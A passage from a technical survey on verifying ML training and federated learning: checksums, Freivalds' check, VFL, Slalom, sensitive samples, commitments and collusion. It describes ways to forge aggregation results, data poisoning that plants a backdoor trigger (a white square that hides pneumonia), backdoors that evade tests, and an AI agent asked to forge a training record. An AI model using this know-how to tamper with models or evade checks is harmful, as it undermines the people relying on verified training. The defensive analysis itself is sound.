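Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer is malicious and controls the training code, the data and the machine's memory, but cannot break standard cryptography. They also assume that the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate the program that signs the records, even though it runs on the trainer's machine. The program's only protection is obfuscation, which makes its code and keys hard to extract. A trainer who extracted the keys could sign a record of a run that never took place. Liu and Sharma asked an AI coding agent to forge a record, and it failed after eight hours, but they do not claim that the protection is complete. Their formal proof also allows a cryptographic proof of the checking program in place of obfuscation, which would remove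 the assumption about tampering, but they chose obfuscation because it is faster.

The verifier must also know the initial weights and optimiser state, because the records cannot show what someone put into the model before the run began.

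## Embedding secret check values in the data

A spot check requires someone to repeat or prove part of the work. Data embedding instead works as follows:

1. The verifier chooses check values whose correct outcome it already knows or can compute with little work.
2. It mixes them into the data so that the server cannot pick them out.
3. The server processes everything it receives.
4. The verifier compares the outcome of the check values with what it expected. If they match, it removes them and uses the rest. If not, it rejects the whole result.

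How much a match proves depends on how closely the check values are tied to the rest of the data. Without any tie, a server could return correct check values even if everything else were wrong.

### Checksums and planted answers

In 1984 Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham proposed embedded values as a defence against faulty hardware. Before multiplying A by W, the computer adds a row to A that holds the total of each column. Matrix multiplication preserves sums, so the extra row of the product should hold the column totals of the product. With the matrices from the sum-check example, this gives

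A = [1 2; 3 5; **4 7**], W = [4 1; 2 3], AW = [8 7; 22 18; **30 25**].

The totals are right, since 8 + 22 = 30 and 7 + 18 = 25. If a fault turns the 18 into 19, the second column adds up to 26 instead of 25. An extra column in W, holding the row totals, shows in the same way that the error is in the second row. The row and column together identify the wrong entry, so the computer can correct it.

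Faults occur at random, but a cheating server can choose errors that leave every row and column total correct. For example, it could return [9 6; 21 19] in place of [8 7; 22 18].

Planted answers work for jobs that consist of many independent tasks, such as searching for a password by trying millions of candidates. An organiser may pay strangers on the internet to search a share of the candidates each. *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) describes ways to stop these participants from claiming payment for work they skipped. The organiser picks, say, ten candidates from a participant's share, computes their scrambled forms, and adds these to the list of targets. The participant cannot tell the planted targets from the real one. A participant that tries only half of its candidates finds all ten with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, about one in a thousand. The participant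 must not know how many answers are planted, or it could stop after finding the last one.

A verifier cannot embed check values in a training run this way, because each step starts from the previous step's result. But the verifier can use check values that rely on the structure of the sums and matrix products within a step.

### Checking a sum: VFL

In federated learning, the aggregator mainly adds up participants' updates. *VFL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) lets participants check the total by hiding one secret point in each update. The method relies on two facts about polynomials: m points determine a polynomial of degree m − 1, and adding two polynomials adds their values at every point.

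Before training, a trusted party gives all participants two secret lists of numbers, a₁, …, a_m and b₁, …, b_m, with no number in both. It also gives each participant *i* a secret number Aᵢ and tells everyone the total A of these numbers. In every round, the parties do the following for each coordinate of the update:

1. Participant *i* masks its value with random numbers that cancel out in the total.
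2. It splits the masked value into m − 1 random parts that add up to it.
3. It finds the polynomial Fᵢ that takes these parts as its values at a₁, …, a_{m−1} and takes the value Aᵢ at a_m.
4. It sends the aggregator the values of Fᵢ at b₁, …, b_m.
5. The aggregator adds up what it received for each of these m points and returns the m totals.
6. From the totals, each participant reconstructs F, the sum of all the polynomials, and checks that F(a_m) = A. If so, F(a₁) + … + F(a_{m−1}) is the sum of the updates.

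The aggregator sees only values at unknown points, so it learns neither the updates nor their sum.

A small example has two participants, m = 3 and arithmetic modulo 97. The parts go at the points 1 and 2, the check point is 3, and the participants send values at 4, 5 and 6. Their updates are 12 and 9. The example leaves out the masks because they would cancel.

| | Parts | Check number | Polynomial | Values at 4, 5 and 6 |
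|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 5 and 7 | 11 | x² − x + 5 | 17, 25, 35 |
| Participant 2 | 6 and 3 | 4 | 2x² − 9x + 13 | 9, 18, 31 |
| Total | 11 and 10 | 15 | 3x² − 10x + 18 | 26, 43, 66 |

An honest aggregator returns 26, 43 and 66. The participants use these values to reconstruct 3x² − 10x + 18 and find that it equals 15 at x = 3. They then add its values at x = 1 and x = 2, which are 11 and 10, to get the correct total of 21.

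If the aggregator returns 67 instead of 66, the reconstructed polynomial is off by (x − 4)(x − 5)/2, which equals 1 at x = 3, so the participants get 16 instead of 15 and reject the result. Without the check, they would have accepted a total of 30.

The general bound follows from counting roots. Whatever the aggregator changes, the reconstructed polynomial differs from F by some nonzero polynomial E of degree at most m − 1, and the forgery passes only if E(a_m) = 0. Such a polynomial has at most m − 1 roots. The check point can be any of the p − m field elements that are not among the b's, so an aggregator with no information about it succeeds with probability at most

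(m − 1)/(p − m).

In the example, this is 2/94, or about 2%. For m = 4 and a field of about 2⁶⁴ elements, it is about one in 6 × 10¹⁸.

Fu and colleagues tested VFL with 20 participants and a network of 1.2 million parameters. With m = 4, each participant took about a third of a second to check a round, regardless of the number of participants. They also report no extra traffic, because each participant packs its m values into a single number. However, four independent 64-bit values do not fit into 64 bits, so at full precision the messages would be about four times as long.

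### When the check point is no longer secret

The bound depends on the aggregator knowing nothing about the check point. An aggregator that knows all the points can pick an E that is zero there. In the example, it can use E(x) = −(x − 3)(x − 6)/2, which equals 1 at x = 4 and x = 5, and 0 at x = 3 and x = 6. It then returns 27, 44 and 66. The participants get the expected 15 at the check point and accept a total of 14 instead of 21. This forgery always passes, however large the field is.

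Every participant knows the points, so any participant can leak them. Fu and colleagues allow for participants who help the aggregator spy on others, and argue that the other updates stay private even if all but two participants do so. But Gao, Luo and colleagues (2023) point out in *VCD-FL* that the check on the total is not protected against this collusion.

The aggregator may not even need an accomplice, because VFL keeps the same secrets for the whole of training. In the example, the check at x = 3 amounts to the equation

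3y₁ − 3y₂ + y₃ = A,

where y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the returned totals. The values that each participant sends satisfy the same equation with Aᵢ on the right. (The aggregator can read these values, since the packing parameters are not secret.) If it subtracts a participant's values in one round from those in the next, Aᵢ drops out and the differences satisfy 3d₁ − 3d₂ + d₃ = 0. The factors 3, −3 and 1 are the same for every coordinate, so two independent equations of this kind reveal their ratio. That is enough to construct forgeries like the one above, and a network of 1.2 million parameters supplies 1.2 million equations after two rounds.

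An even simpler attack is to return the previous round's totals, which still pass. The participants could prevent both attacks by deriving new numbers Aᵢ from a shared seed in every round. A participant who leaked the seed and the points would still defeat the check.

Gao and colleagues try to withstand such leaks with a second check. Before the aggregator receives anything, each participant sends the others U·gᵢ, where gᵢ is its update and U is a fixed matrix that all participants know. Once the aggregator has returned a total g, the participants jointly draw a random vector R and test whether

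R·(U·g) = Σᵢ R·(U·gᵢ).

R does not exist until the aggregator has answered, so nobody can leak it in advance. Gao and colleagues conclude that the check works as long as one participant is honest. They also use it to diagnose why a total is wrong. Failing both checks suggests a lazy aggregator, while failing only the new one suggests collusion.

However, U must be singular (have no inverse), or the participants could use the inverse to read one another's updates. A singular matrix maps some nonzero vectors to zero. For example, U = [1 2; 2 4] maps (2, −1) to zero, so a total that is off by (2, −1) passes for every R. A participant who leaks U along with the secret points therefore lets the aggregator forge totals that pass both checks. Pedersen commitments to the updates would prevent this, because their binding property does not depend on a secret that participants share.

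### Freivalds' check for matrix products

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for a claimed product C of two n-by-n matrices A and B. The verifier draws a random vector r and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr.

The check computes Br first and then multiplies the result by A, so it only multiplies matrices by vectors. Each of the three matrix-vector products takes n² multiplications. For n = 1,000, the check takes 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute AB.

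For the same small matrices without the checksums, and with r = (10, 30), Wr = (70, 13) and A(Wr) = (96, 81) modulo 97. Multiplying the correct product by r also gives (96, 81). If the server returns 19 instead of 18, the second number becomes 14 and the verifier rejects the result.

If the entry of C in row i and column j is wrong, the check passes only if row i of C − AB, multiplied by r, gives zero. For any fixed values of the other entries of r, exactly one value of rⱼ makes the result zero, and the verifier draws that value with probability 1/p. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/p, and k independent checks reduce this bound to 1/pᵏ.

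Huang and Abraham's column of row totals is the special case r = (1, 1). The forged matrix [9 6; 21 19] passes this check because the errors in each row are +1 and −1, which cancel when both entries have equal weight. A server that does not know r cannot arrange for its errors to cancel.

### Planted rows and secret combinations

A verifier could also choose an unrelated random row t, compute tB itself, plant t in A, and check only that row of the answer. This would expose a server that returned random numbers or used a different B throughout. But the check covers only the planted row, so a server that falsifies one row out of 1,001 has a one in 1,001 chance of being caught.

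Planted rows are thus spot checks, so the formula for sampled steps applies to them. If 1% of the rows are false, the verifier needs 299 planted rows to detect this with 95% probability. With n = 1,000, these rows increase the server's work by 30%. The verifier must also do 299 million multiplications to compute their correct results, a hundred times as many as Freivalds' check requires.

The verifier can check the whole product using a secret combination of all the rows. It picks a random row of coefficients s, computes (sA)B, and compares the result with sC. This is Freivalds' check applied from the left, with the same error bound. The verifier must keep s hidden until the server has answered. It should not even append sA to A as an extra row, because if A is invertible, the server can solve for s.

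Mixing can give a planted row the same power. Suppose a is a row of data and t is a random planted row. The verifier sends a + 2t and 3a + 7t instead of a and t. If the server returns y₁ and y₂, then y₂ − 3y₁ should equal tB. A server that adds errors e₁ and e₂ to its answers passes only if e₂ = 3e₁, and the verifier keeps the factor 3 secret. One planted row therefore checks both answers, and the mixing also hides the data. Mixing a thousand rows with one another this way would take as much work as the multiplication itself, so a practical scheme has to mix them in a simpler pattern.

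*PVD-FL* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) bases a federated system with no central server on a verifiable multiplication of encrypted matrices. According to Korneev and Ramon, the participants embed random vectors in their data before they share it, then check that the other parties multiplied these vectors correctly. Matrix products occur throughout training, so PVD-FL is meant to verify the aggregation and, unlike VFL, the participants' local computations. Each participant's extra computation and traffic grow in proportion to the size of the model. Korneev and Ramon rate the system as secure only if no more than a certain fraction of the participants forge data.

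PVD-FL verifies only the linear layers, not a full training step, as Li, Cheng and colleagues (2024) note in *A polynomial proxy model approach to verifiable decentralized federated learning*. Korneev and Ramon report that its designers acknowledge it remains open to poisoning. A participant can train on mislabelled examples and still pass every check by doing the multiplications correctly.

### Slalom: Freivalds' check for inference

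*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) uses Freivalds' check to speed up inference in an enclave. The enclave passes every matrix product to an untrusted graphics processor in the same machine, checks the answer, and computes the nonlinear steps itself. In VGG16, an image network, the nonlinear steps make up about 1.5% of the computation. Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many inputs per second as the enclave could alone.

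In a fully connected layer, the original form of Freivalds' check saves nothing when the network handles one input at a time. The product xW of a vector and a matrix takes one multiplication per weight, and so does the first step of the check. (An ordinary convolutional layer uses each weight many times per input, so there the check saves work even for a single input.) Slalom avoids the first step altogether, because a model's weights do not change during inference. The enclave picks a secret vector s and computes Ws once. For every later input x, it tests whether the answer y satisfies

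y·s = x·(Ws).

This takes one multiplication for each number in x and y. The enclave also no longer needs W, which reduces VGG16's memory use there from 550 to 36 megabytes. The enclave can reuse s as long as s stays secret. Over N checks, the chance of missing an error grows at most N-fold.

Slalom can also hide the input from the graphics processor. The enclave chooses a random vector q and computes qW in advance. It then sends x + q instead of x and subtracts qW from the answer. Each q is used only once. With this protection, Slalom was still 4 to 11 times faster than the enclave alone.

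Training is harder because the weights change after every step, which makes the stored values useless. Recomputing qW would take as much work as computing the layer itself, so hiding the data this way no longer saves work. Freivalds' check still works well on batches. For a fully connected network with ten million weights and a batch of 64, checking all the matrix products in a training step takes roughly 35 million multiplications, or about 2% of the 1.9 billion that the step requires.

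The verifier needs the result of every product, including a gradient for each weight. At four bytes per number, the gradients alone take up 40 megabytes per step, or about 3 terabytes over the 78,200 steps of the CIFAR-10 example. Slalom already exchanges more than 50 megabytes for a single VGG16 prediction, which is practical only because the enclave and the graphics processor are in the same machine. A remote client would do better with a sum-check proof, which lets it verify a chain of layers without receiving the intermediate results.

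### Test inputs for a whole model

A client that trains a model and then rents a server to run it can check the whole model as a single operation. The client records the model's outputs for a few test inputs before uploading it. Later, the client mixes these inputs with its ordinary queries and compares the server's outputs with the recorded ones.

Ordinary inputs make poor tests. A network that recognises a clear picture of a 7 will usually still recognise it after someone has tampered with the weights. In 2018 Zecheng He, Tianwei Zhang and Ruby Lee proposed *sensitive samples*, inputs chosen so that even small changes to the weights show in the output. If the weights θ change by a small amount δ, the output for an input x changes by approximately

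J(x)·δ,

where J(x) holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The client starts from an ordinary input and adjusts it step by step to increase the sum of the squared entries of J(x). It also keeps the input looking natural, so that the server does not recognise it as a test.

One sensitive sample is not enough for a network that uses ReLU, because when a neuron is inactive for an input, small changes to the weights leading into it do not affect the output. The client therefore selects several samples that together activate as many neurons as possible. He, Zhang and Lee report that fewer than ten queries detected tampering more than 99% of the time. The comparison works best if the service returns probabilities, since a small change in the weights may shift a probability without changing the top answer.

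These tests can expose a server that has compressed the model to save money, or an attacker who has retrained it on poisoned data, but they cannot rule out every change. Ten test inputs with ten outputs each give a hundred numbers, while the model may have ten million weights. To a first approximation, a change to the weights leaves all the test answers the same if it satisfies just a hundred equations in ten million unknowns. An attacker who knows the test inputs can compute such a change.

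Some backdoors escape even tests the attacker does not know about. For instance, sensitive samples would not expose Goldwasser and colleagues' signature-based backdoor, because the clean and tampered models would produce the same outputs on those samples.

The server can also use the original model for queries that look like tests and answer the rest with one that needs less computation. A passed test shows only that the server answered the test queries correctly. The client also needs the correct model to compute the expected answers. A client who outsources the training has no such reference, so sensitive samples can protect a finished model but cannot show that a server trained it as declared.

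### Nonlinear steps

Check values for sums and matrix products work because these operations are linear. Adding two rows and then multiplying by a matrix W gives the same result as multiplying first and then adding. ReLU is not linear. For example, ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1, but ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. A check row that starts as the sum of the other rows therefore generally stops being their sum after the first activation, so an embedded value cannot be carried through a whole network and compared at the end.

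The verifier has to complete the check after each matrix product and handle the nonlinear step by another method. Slalom's enclave computes this step itself, which takes little computation but requires the enclave to receive every layer's result. Zero-knowledge proofs represent the step with bits or lookup tables, which takes the prover more computation, but the verifier doesn't have to handle the intermediate results.

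Rounding is also nonlinear, so the verifier must check the exact product before the server scales it back. Ordinary floating-point results would not pass an exact comparison. Slalom therefore converts inputs and weights to fixed-point numbers with eight binary places and works modulo 2²⁴ − 3. The conversion reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point in the models tested. If r is drawn from the whole field, a single check misses an error with a probability of about one in 17 million.

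### Secrets and outsiders

How long a check value must stay secret depends on when the verifier chooses it. In Freivalds' check, the verifier can draw r after the server has committed to an answer, so there is nothing to leak beforehand. With embedded values, the verifier sends them with the data, before the server answers. If the verifier reuses them, they must stay secret until it stops using them.

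Reuse also lets the server learn from the verifier's reactions. If a verifier always plants its check row in the same place among 1,001 rows, the server can falsify a different row each time. Every accepted answer rules out one position, and the first rejection reveals the check row. A verifier can prevent this by choosing a new position each time, or by no longer using the server after a single rejection. Guessing a secret point this way in a field of 2⁶⁴ elements would take far too many attempts.

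Because the check values are secret, a passed check convinces only those who took part. Anyone who knows VFL's secret points can write down a record with a false total that passes, as the colluding aggregator did above, so a regulator who later receives a record cannot tell whether it is genuine. This is one reason Rizzini and colleagues leave VFL and similar schemes out of their survey of verifiable federated learning. Giving the regulator the secrets would not help much, because the regulator would still have to trust everyone else who holds them.

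With Freivalds' check, by contrast, anyone who has the three matrices can draw a new r and repeat the test without trusting whoever ran it before. But in training, those matrices contain private data or values computed from it.

Rizzini and colleagues' other reason is that these schemes check little. VFL tests whether the aggregator added the updates correctly. It also detects a missing update, because the total A includes every participant's number, but the check fails in the same way when a participant merely loses its connection. VFL cannot show that the aggregator applied a declared rule for admitting updates, or that an update came from a particular dataset or from the declared training procedure.

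Whether the lack of outside verification matters depends on who relies on the model. Suppose five factories train a fault detector together for their own use. Each takes part in every round and can check every total, and nobody else needs convincing. If they trust one another to send honest updates and keep the secrets, VFL with fresh check numbers protects them against a dishonest aggregator, without circuits or proofs. If they had to show a safety authority how they trained the model, the check would not help.

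Rizzini and colleagues accept that future work could combine such schemes with another mechanism that covers whatever those schemes leave out. VeriML already does something similar for outsourced training by placing Freivalds' check inside a zero-knowledge proof that also covers the nonlinear steps.

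## What changes when the party being checked owns the data

Checks on outsourced work rely on the client having the data before the server does. The client can sign the records, compute the commitment to them, number the rows or plant check values among them. In federated learning, the participant that does the training also owns the data, and the verifier, usually the aggregator, may not see it. A dishonest participant can therefore falsify the data as well as the computation.

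The secret part of the computation also changes. When a company proves that its closed model produced an answer, it keeps the weights secret from a client who knows the input. In federated learning, the participant's input is secret, while everyone knows the weights at the start of a round.

Suppose ten hospitals train a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, and each has 6,400 labelled scans. In every round, a hospital starts from the shared model, makes one pass over its scans in 100 batches of 64, and sends its update to the aggregator. After 50 rounds, each hospital has taken 5,000 training steps. The aggregator wants to know whether Hospital A did this honestly.

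### Four claims about an update

Rizzini and colleagues distinguish four claims that a participant may have to prove:

- *Data binding*: the data behind the update is the data that the participant registered, usually by publishing a commitment.
- *Training correctness*: the participant computed the update from the current shared model by the declared training rule, on data that matches the commitment.
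- *Admissibility*: the update meets declared conditions, such as a limit on its size.
- *Freshness*: the evidence belongs to this round and is not a copy from an earlier one.

The count for each claim is the number of systems, out of 13 federated systems, that address it, some only partly. The last column shows why a single claim is not enough.

| Claim | Systems (of 13) | What Hospital A could do if it proved only this |
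|---|---|---|
| Data binding | 2 | register its scans, then send random numbers |
| Training correctness | 6 | train on invented scans, or on different scans in every round |
| Admissibility | 5 | send random numbers within the limit |
| Freshness | 1 | send new random numbers in every round |

Data binding and training correctness together show that the update came from the declared training on the registered data. Neither implies the other.

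A correctly trained update is guaranteed to be admissible only if the training rule enforces the admissibility conditions. Suppose the limit on an update's length is 1 and honest training produces an update of length 2.5. If the rule requires participants to shrink such updates, Hospital A multiplies its update by 0.4, and the proof of training covers this step. If the rule doesn't require shrinking, a correctly trained update can exceed the limit. An admissible update also need not come from any training.

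A size limit still reduces the damage a participant can do. Hospital A has a tenth of all scans and therefore a tenth of the weight in the average, so with a limit of 1 it can move the shared model by at most 0.1 per round. According to *PRoVeFL* (2026), the earlier systems ELSA, ACORN and EIFFeL enforce such limits.

To prevent a proof from being reused, the statement it proves should include the round number, the current shared model, the participant's identity and its data commitment. Without the round number and the current model, Hospital A could send last week's update with last week's valid proof. Without the identity and the data commitment, Hospital B could copy Hospital A's update and proof and submit them as its own. In *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), a program on a shared ledger also compares hashes of the submitted models and flags any participant that reuses an old one. This catches only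 exact copies, since changing one weight slightly gives a new hash.

### Committing to private data

Hospital A can commit to its scans with a Merkle tree. It hashes each scan together with its label and a random number, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. The random numbers stop anyone from confirming a guess at a record by hashing it. To show that a scan belongs to the tree, the hospital supplies the 13 neighbouring hashes on the path to the root. It can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it knows such a path without revealing the scan or the path.

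The hospital publishes the root before the first round, and every later proof refers to it. In one protocol, participants register their roots when they join. Korneev and Ramon, who describe the protocol, point out that this prevents one-shot poisoning, in which a participant swaps in harmful data for a single round. It also prevents the hospital from tailoring its data to the current state of the shared model.

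The commitment can also fix the number of records, which determines each participant's weight in the average. According to Zhang and Yu, one way participants cheat is by misreporting how much data they have. If Hospital A claimed 64,000 scans instead of 6,400, its weight would rise from 10% to 53%. A proof that the tree has 6,400 different leaves prevents this, but the hospital could still fill the tree with slightly altered copies of its scans before publishing the root.

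Real datasets also change as hospitals admit new patients and some patients withdraw their consent. Zhang and Yu describe a system in which participants build a new tree at intervals and store each root on a blockchain. Each new root gives the hospital another opportunity to replace records, so it should also prove that the new tree differs from the old one only by the declared additions and removals.

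After a patient withdraws, the hospital can prove that the patient's scan is missing from every batch by showing that each committed item differs from it. The proof rules out only exact copies, so the hospital could change one pixel and keep training on the altered scan.

### Layer proofs with a hidden input

To finish checking a layer proof, the aggregator needs a value computed from the input, but it doesn't have the input. Hospital A therefore states the value, proves that it matches the committed data, and masks its messages to hide the data. A provider does the same when its weights are hidden.

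The weights are public only at the start of the round. After the first step, they depend on the data of the 64 patients in that batch. In plain gradient descent, anyone who sees the weights before and after a step can subtract them and divide by the learning rate to get the batch's gradient. The hospital therefore commits to the weights after each step and reveals only the final update. If the aggregator isn't allowed to see individual updates either, the proof can refer to a commitment to the final update instead of the update itself.

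With these additions, proofs designed for outsourcing also work for local training. Korneev and Ramon expect this to hold for most such techniques. zkDL and Kaizen already hide the data and the intermediate weights. VeriDL is less suitable because its encoding would let a curious aggregator recover the pixels.

The aggregator learns the update, the number of scans and the fact that the update is correct. Hospital A can no longer skip steps, select convenient batches or invent an update, but it can still falsify scans and labels before it publishes the root.

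Participants often add random noise to an update so that it reveals less about individual patients, but this also makes the update harder to check. If Hospital A could choose the noise freely, it could describe any update as an honest result plus noise. Letting the aggregator choose the noise would defeat its purpose, because the aggregator could subtract it. Rizzini and colleagues report that two systems use a *verifiable random function*. The hospital computes the noise from a secret key and a public input, and can prove that it did so correctly without revealing the key. It must commit to the key beforehand, or it could try many keys and keep the noise it prefers.

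### Recursive proofs across rounds

The number of proofs matters if everyone in the example has to check everyone else. Ten hospitals run 50,000 training steps over the 50 rounds, so with one proof per step, a regulator would have to check 50,000 proofs. If each hospital combines its steps from each round into one recursive proof, the regulator would have 500 to check. If each hospital combines all its rounds into one proof, the regulator would have ten.

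Combining rounds into one proof requires a small change to the recursion. Each step of an ordinary training run starts from the prover's own previous weights, but the first step of a federated round starts from the new shared model, which also contains the other hospitals' updates. The circuit must therefore start from the published model every 100 steps. The aggregator still needs one proof per round, because a proof that arrives after round 50 is too late to keep a false update out of the average. The combined proof is mainly useful to later auditors.

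Korneev and Ramon wrote in 2024 that nobody had studied efficient recursive proofs for federated learning. Rizzini and colleagues have since found one system, VerifBFL, that uses recursive proofs on the participants' side, but those proofs show that a model reaches a certain accuracy, not that the participant followed the training rule.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) comes closer. In its design, the trainer commits to its data, a list of the sources, the preprocessing code and the rules for which records are eligible. The trainer either draws batches using a public seed or keeps the selection hidden and proves that it is valid. It then proves each training step, combines the proofs from each pass into one, and combines those into a final proof. Rizzini and colleagues point out that a single circuit like this can cover all four claims with little more work than proving the training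 alone.

### Spot checks in short rounds

A spot check works in federated learning if someone is allowed to repeat the sampled steps or if the participant proves that it computed them correctly. Repeating a step requires an enclave, either on Hospital A's own machine, as in TrustFL, or on the aggregator's side, where the scans would have to be sent. If the hospital proves the sampled steps instead, the scans stay at the hospital and nobody has to trust an enclave.

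In all three cases, the aggregator learns the update and whether the sampled steps were correct. Hospital A can still falsify the steps that nobody samples, but it can't avoid much work this way. If it skipped 30 of the 100 steps in a round, sampling ten of the 100 would catch it with a probability of about 97%.

As in outsourcing, sabotage is harder to catch, because one false step per round is enough. Suppose the aggregator checks six random steps per round, or 300 over the whole run. If Hospital A falsifies one step in every round, the aggregator has about a 95% chance of detecting this by the end. But the chance in any single round is only 6%, so there is an even chance that the shared model will contain 11 false updates before the aggregator detects any.

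In outsourcing, a client that discovers a problem late loses time but can refuse to pay. In federated learning, the other hospitals would also have to go back to an earlier model and repeat their own training. Limiting the size of updates reduces the damage done before the problem is discovered.

### Signatures by the data's owner

In VeriDL, the data owner signs the records before giving them to the server, so the server can't change them without detection. When Hospital A is both owner and prover, its signature no longer prevents undetected changes, because the hospital can relabel a hundred scans and sign them again.

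A signature can still show which participant sent an update. In *zkFL-Health* (2025), a design for medical data, each participant commits to its update and signs the update or the commitment. Nobody else can then submit an update in Hospital A's name, and Hospital A can't later deny sending its own. But the signature is valid even if the update is false.

A signature protects the data itself only if it comes from someone other than the data's owner. If an independent laboratory signed every test result, for example, a hospital could prove in zero knowledge that all its committed results carry valid signatures. The hospital could still leave results out, but it couldn't invent new ones without the laboratory's help.

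### Why embedded check values fail here

Data embedding requires one party to choose the check values and another, who can't recognise them, to do the computation. When a hospital trains on its own data, there is no good way to divide these roles.

If Hospital A plants the check values, it knows the answers and can return them correctly while falsifying everything else. In the earlier example of mixed rows, a cheating server fails the check because it doesn't know the secret factor 3, but Hospital A would know the factor because it chose it.

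VFL has the same limitation. In the numerical example, participant 1 hides its update of 12 by building a polynomial through that update and the check number 11. If it had invented an update of 90, it could have built a polynomial through the same check number, and the total would still have passed the check.

If the aggregator instead plants check values by sending Hospital A some scans to include in the training, the hospital can tell them from its own and treat them differently. Training also returns one combined gradient per batch, not a separate answer for each scan. Even if the aggregator knew the correct gradient for the scans it sent, it couldn't separate their contribution from that of the hospital's scans, which it can't see.

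Freivalds' check doesn't require planting anything, because the verifier can draw its random vector after the hospital has committed to an answer. But to test a product AW = Z, the verifier has to multiply by A, which contains private scans or values computed from them. The hospital can do this multiplication inside a zero-knowledge proof, as the server does in VeriML, and the assurance then comes from the proof and the commitments.

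Embedded check values still work when participants process one another's encrypted data, as in PVD-FL, the decentralised system by Zhao and colleagues. Suppose Hospital A hides random vectors in its matrices, encrypts them, and sends them to Hospital B to multiply. Hospital B can't tell the check values from the data, and Hospital A can compare the result with what it expects. For this operation, the two hospitals are again client and server.

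Hospital B learns nothing about the scans if the encryption is secure, and it can't falsify the product without a high risk of detection. The check doesn't test whether Hospital A is honest, since the products would be just as correct if it had invented the scans.

### True, representative and unpoisoned data

Hospital A could prove all four claims and still damage the model. Suppose it adds a small white square to 64 of its 6,400 scans, all of them showing pneumonia, and labels them "healthy". It then publishes the root and trains as declared. The network may learn to overlook pneumonia whenever the square is present, even though every proof is valid. Rizzini and colleagues state that poisoning remains possible when a participant has validly committed to harmful samples.

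A proof of training, as Melissaris and colleagues define it for boosted trees, shows only that the prover knows a dataset from which the declared algorithm produces the model. A hospital could generate 6,400 artificial images, commit to them, train on them correctly and still produce a valid proof.

The data may also be unrepresentative. Hospital A might register only scans from patients under 50. It could prove statements about the committed records, such as that at least a third list an age over 65, but the hospital entered those ages itself and could have falsified them.

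A commitment does make later inspection possible. Suppose an auditor with access to the hospital's files picks 299 committed records at random and compares them with the originals. If 1% of the records have been altered, the formula for spot checks gives the auditor about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The auditor must be allowed to see the records and be able to recognise a false one. The comparison would not catch a wrong diagnosis that was already in the original file.

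### When a participant and the aggregator collude

According to Zhang and Yu, methods for checking participants usually assume that the server follows the protocol, while methods for checking the server assume that the participants do. Neither assumption holds if Hospital A and the aggregator collude.

A dishonest aggregator could accept Hospital A's update without a valid proof, reveal the batch seed before the hospital commits to its data, or tell the hospital in advance which steps will be checked. Publishing non-interactive proofs solves the first problem, because the other hospitals can check them too. To prevent the other two, all the hospitals can jointly generate the random numbers that set the batch seed and select the steps to check, after the commitments are public.

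Deriving the sample from a hash of the commitments would be simpler, but it is unsafe for a spot check. If a hospital skipped 30 of 100 steps, ten random samples would have a 2.8% chance of missing all the skipped steps. The hospital could change a random number in one of its commitments, compute the new sample, and repeat this until the sample contained no skipped steps, which would take about 35 attempts on average.

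More basically, a check on the sum does not verify the updates themselves. In the VFL example, the updates are 12 and 9, so the correct total is 21. If the aggregator wants a total of 30, participant 1 can submit 21 instead of 12, and the check passes because 21 and 9 add up to 30. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) gives this reason for promising only privacy, and not a correct result, when a server and some users collude. If participants also had to prove that their updates came from training, participant 1 could no longer choose its update freely.

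One attacker can also pose as several participants. Rizzini and colleagues found no system that fully prevents this when anyone may join. Ten hospitals that know one another can prevent it by checking identities before training.

Some researchers have treated collusion as unsolvable because of a result by Gordon, Katz and colleagues (2015) in *Multi-Client Verifiable Computation with Stronger Security Guarantees*. In their setting, several clients want a server to compute a function of their private inputs. After a setup phase, each client sends the server one message per computation and receives one reply. The clients never communicate directly. Gordon and colleagues construct a protocol that is secure against either a dishonest server or any group of dishonest clients. They also prove that no such protocol can keep inputs private and results correct for every function if the server colludes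 with even one client, even if that client follows the protocol.

The proof uses two clients:

1. The first client's input is a program C, and the second client's input is a number x. The server should return C(x).
2. Once the first client has sent its only message, the second client and the server together have everything they need to compute C(x). They can also replace x with any other number and compute the result again, as often as they like.
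3. If the protocol is secure, they learn nothing about C beyond these results. The first client's message, together with the setup data, is then a perfectly scrambled version of C that anyone can run but nobody can understand.
4. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that a method for scrambling every program in this way can't exist. A protocol that is secure for every function therefore can't exist either.

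The result holds only under certain conditions. Gordon and colleagues note that protocols with more rounds of messages can withstand any combination of dishonest parties. Security is also possible if the inputs don't have to stay private, using succinct proofs that rely on stronger cryptographic assumptions.

The VerSA paper cites the theorem as its reason for leaving collusion aside. Korneev and Ramon doubt that the theorem applies, because participants in federated learning can send one another messages and prove their computations interactively. The theorem also rules out only a protocol that works for all functions, whereas a federated aggregator usually computes just a weighted sum. If Hospital A and the aggregator learn the total for one choice of Hospital A's update, they can work out the total for any other choice by subtraction. They learn nothing new by repeating the computation,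 so the argument about scrambled programs doesn't apply. This doesn't prove that a secure protocol exists, and Korneev and Ramon leave designing one as an open problem.

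## Systems that prove a participant's local training

Only a few systems prove that a participant did the training, and they cover simple models. Korneev and Ramon's comparison includes three that use zero-knowledge proofs: one by Rückel, Sedlmeir and Hofmann for linear regression, one by Heiss and colleagues for a small feedforward network, and Federify for a naive Bayes classifier. A fourth system, zkPPFL, proves the training of a small neural network one step at a time. Other systems prove something that takes less computation, such as that the participant's update is within a size limit.

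### Linear regression and naive Bayes

Training is easiest to prove for linear regression because it contains no nonlinear function. For an example with features x and label y, a model with weights w predicts w·x, and the gradient of half the squared error is (w·x − y)·x. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Practical Federated Learning on Blockchain* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the system by Rückel, Sedlmeir and Hofmann lets participants check that the others computed their updates from data they had committed to, but it supports only linear regression.

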